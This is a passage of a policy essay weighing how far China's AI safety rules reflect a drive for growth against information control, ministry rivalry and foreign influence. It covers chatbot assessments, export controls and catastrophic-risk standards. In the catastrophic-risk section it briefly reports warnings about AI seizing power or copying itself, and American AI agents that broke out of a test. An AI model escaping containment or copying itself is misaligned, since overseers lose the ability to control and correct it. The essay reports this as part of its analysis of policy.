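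Rivalry between ministries is harder to separate from the emphasis on growth. The Cyberspace Administration dominated AI regulation from 2020 to 2022 and issued the April 2023 draft alone. The NDRC was the second of seven agencies to sign the final version, and Singer and Sheehan note that the order of signatures affects budgets and careers. The NDRC also gained a role in checking how new regulations affect the economy. If the NDRC had lost this contest, the rules might have been stricter even if Beijing had wanted growth just as much.

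There is also evidence that China has learned from abroad. Shortly before DeepSeek-R1 appeared in early 2025, Chinese companies announced safety commitments very similar to the ones that companies from several countries had made at a summit in Seoul. This learning has limits, however. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss safety, but the Chinese delegation consisted mostly of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

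Fear of unemployment might also influence safety policy. The digest published with Chen's article attributes the cautious tone of the 15th Five-Year Plan to concern that AI could disrupt the labour market, and notes that 42 percent of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Such a concern would be a reason to spread AI more slowly, which conflicts with the growth priority. The plan's own targets and programmes make it hard to believe that unemployment is the main concern.

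### Did the rules come before the growth programme?

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on deepfakes in January 2023. The government announced AI Plus in 2024, so the programme can't explain why these rules exist or why they focus on content.

But Beijing wanted economic benefits from AI long before the AI Plus programme. The 2017 national plan already set large targets for industries that use AI, and heavy investment and very little regulation followed over the next few years. Singer and Sheehan divide the period since then into four eras, in which the priority shifts between control and development depending on the state of the economy and China's confidence in its own technology.

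| Era | Economy and technology | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5 percent a year; China is catching up | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth rebounds to 8.4 percent in 2021; Chinese companies lead in face recognition | Crackdown on technology companies, first AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth falls to 3.1 percent in 2022; ChatGPT shows that China is behind | Softer rules, AI law delayed |
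| Since early 2025 | The economy is weak, but DeepSeek restores confidence | Unclear when they wrote |

This account explains the timing better than a constant preference for growth, which could explain why rules are light but not why the government cracked down on its technology companies in 2020 and eased off less than three years later.

Still, three changes of direction are a small sample, and Singer and Sheehan defined the eras in hindsight. By the time of the crackdown, algorithms were also choosing news, videos and products for hundreds of millions of people, so regulators would have had more reason to act even if the economy had been growing slowly.

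The fourth era is a better test because a weak economy should now lead to looser rules, while confidence in Chinese technology should lead to stricter ones. Since Singer and Sheehan published their paper in July 2025, Beijing has enforced content labels, raised the fines in the Cybersecurity Law, issued rules for AI companions and begun work on a mandatory standard for agents. Youth unemployment stayed high and car sales fell over the same period.

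This suggests that confidence has mattered more than the economy, at least for new rules on public services. But China has also loosened its approach in some ways. On 27 November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI. According to etnet, they would let a company reduce or escape liability for what its AI produced by showing that it had followed the law and taken reasonable precautions. The draft keeps the ban on content that endangers national security or departs from "mainstream" values.

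### Which costly rules did Beijing keep?

The tests China requires for public chatbots are the clearest evidence that its government cares about more than adoption. They cost companies money without making AI more useful, so a government that cared only about adoption would drop them.

Suppose a company sells a scheduling agent to hospitals and offers a symptom checker to the public. The hospitals can use the agent internally without the chatbot assessment. The symptom checker will probably need that assessment, whose test questions must include at least 400 on the group of risks that covers subversion, separatism and pornography, but only 40 on whether the answers are accurate and reliable.

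The company may add as many medical questions as it likes, but if the assessment mainly aimed to give patients useful AI, one would expect the minimums to be reversed. Information control explains the minimums much better than that aim does.

Politics doesn't explain all of China's safety policy. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator penalised three companies that had put services back online without permission or adequate safeguards. The faults it listed included cloning a person's voice without consent and producing guides to exposing people's private information. Regulators in most countries would object to these, whatever they thought about political speech. The rules on AI companions also seem to be motivated more by concern for lonely or suicidal users than by politics.

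Strict rules may also help adoption in the long run, because people avoid products they do not trust. This is a reasonable explanation for rules on labeling fake images and on the safety of medical tools. But if both light and strict rules count as evidence that Beijing wants growth, no rule could count against the growth explanation. It also seems unlikely that blocking answers about Tiananmen makes businesses more willing to adopt AI.

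The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the newest costly measure, a draft list of export controls covering 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict exports of the core technology behind models trained on "important data" if the models have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the size threshold. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, so the rule could affect more companies each year.

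This would be capability-based regulation, and the commerce ministry justifies it partly by the need to keep AI under human control. It could also cause Chinese companies to lose foreign customers just as they are looking for more. But it would not limit training such a model or using it in China, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could build one without a licence and sell it to hospitals across the country.

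The ministry also says it wants to stop criminals and other non-state groups from misusing Chinese AI. Yet the draft would not cover open-source technology that is already public, and it promises automatic licences for some other open-source exports, so a criminal could still download a powerful open model. The controls would do more to keep valuable techniques in China, which serves *anquan* in the sense of national security and also helps Chinese industry.

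### Did catastrophic risk enter policy as growth rose?

Attention to catastrophe rose as AI Plus expanded, which suggests that the emphasis on growth did not crowd it out. In September 2024, six months after the premier introduced AI Plus, the standards committee TC260 first warned about AI that seizes power. It made preventing loss of control a governing principle in September 2025, within weeks of the State Council's AI Plus Opinions. The Five-Year Plan then combined a large programme for applying AI with monitoring and emergency response. According to AI Safety in China, the premier's 2026 work report was the first to call for better AI governance.

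Learning from abroad explains much of this. Before 2023, Chinese discussions of AI safety were largely about content. Singer and Sheehan write that senior academics close to the government began to warn about catastrophic risks as China joined international talks on the subject, including the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. TC260's 2026 framework also describes behaviour very like that of the American agents that broke out of a test that summer.

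A desire to control information doesn't explain warnings about AI that copies itself. Doubt that AGI is near doesn't explain them very well either, although an official who thinks an event is unlikely may still want a plan for it.

The emphasis on growth may have influenced the form of this policy more than its subject. TC260 asks developers to be vigilant, but no ministry has turned the request into a duty to test models before training continues. A voluntary framework lets officials acknowledge a danger without delaying products. But standards committees usually write voluntary frameworks, and TC260 recommended labels for AI output well before they became mandatory, so the form alone does not show that growth was the reason.

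Some Chinese scholars are more optimistic about how growth and safety fit together. They say that the "addition" in AI Plus needs a matching "subtraction" of unsafe practices. On this view, safety rules are part of a successful growth programme.

### How much growth explains

| Feature of policy | How well growth explains it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Softer duties in the final 2023 measures | Well | Some of the draft's duties were impossible to meet |
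| Reduced liability in the 2026 draft data rules | Well | The preference for adjusting rules in small steps |
| Exemption for research and internal use | Fairly well | Private systems can't spread political content to the public |
| No comprehensive AI law | Partly | Divided ministries and a preference for small steps |
| No required tests of frontier models in training | Partly | All four rivals |
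| Tests for political content | Poorly | Information control |
| Labels and rules for AI companions | Poorly | Information control, fraud and harm to users |
| Warnings about catastrophic risk | Poorly | Foreign research and accidents |

China's lack of duties on frontier training is the gap that matters most for catastrophic risk, and its causes are also the hardest to separate. Officials who want growth will not want to burden DeepSeek with such duties, but officials who doubt AGI will also see no need for them. The Cyberspace Administration has mainly been concerned with services that reach the public, which excludes models still in training. Until 2025, there was also no foreign law in force with detailed duties for frontier developers that Chinese drafters could have copied.

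The standards that Wang Ruomeng promised in November could help show whether China's emphasis on growth has delayed safety rules. If they required laboratories to test their largest models for hacking skills during training but let hospitals go on adopting ordinary software freely, they would barely slow AI Plus, since few of the companies that put AI into clinics and factories train frontier models. Beijing could therefore have introduced such a rule years ago without giving up much growth, and doubt about the danger or the lack of a responsible ministry would better explain the delay. If the NDRC instead exempted training because tests would slow down DeepSeek and Alibaba, the growth explanation would look much stronger.
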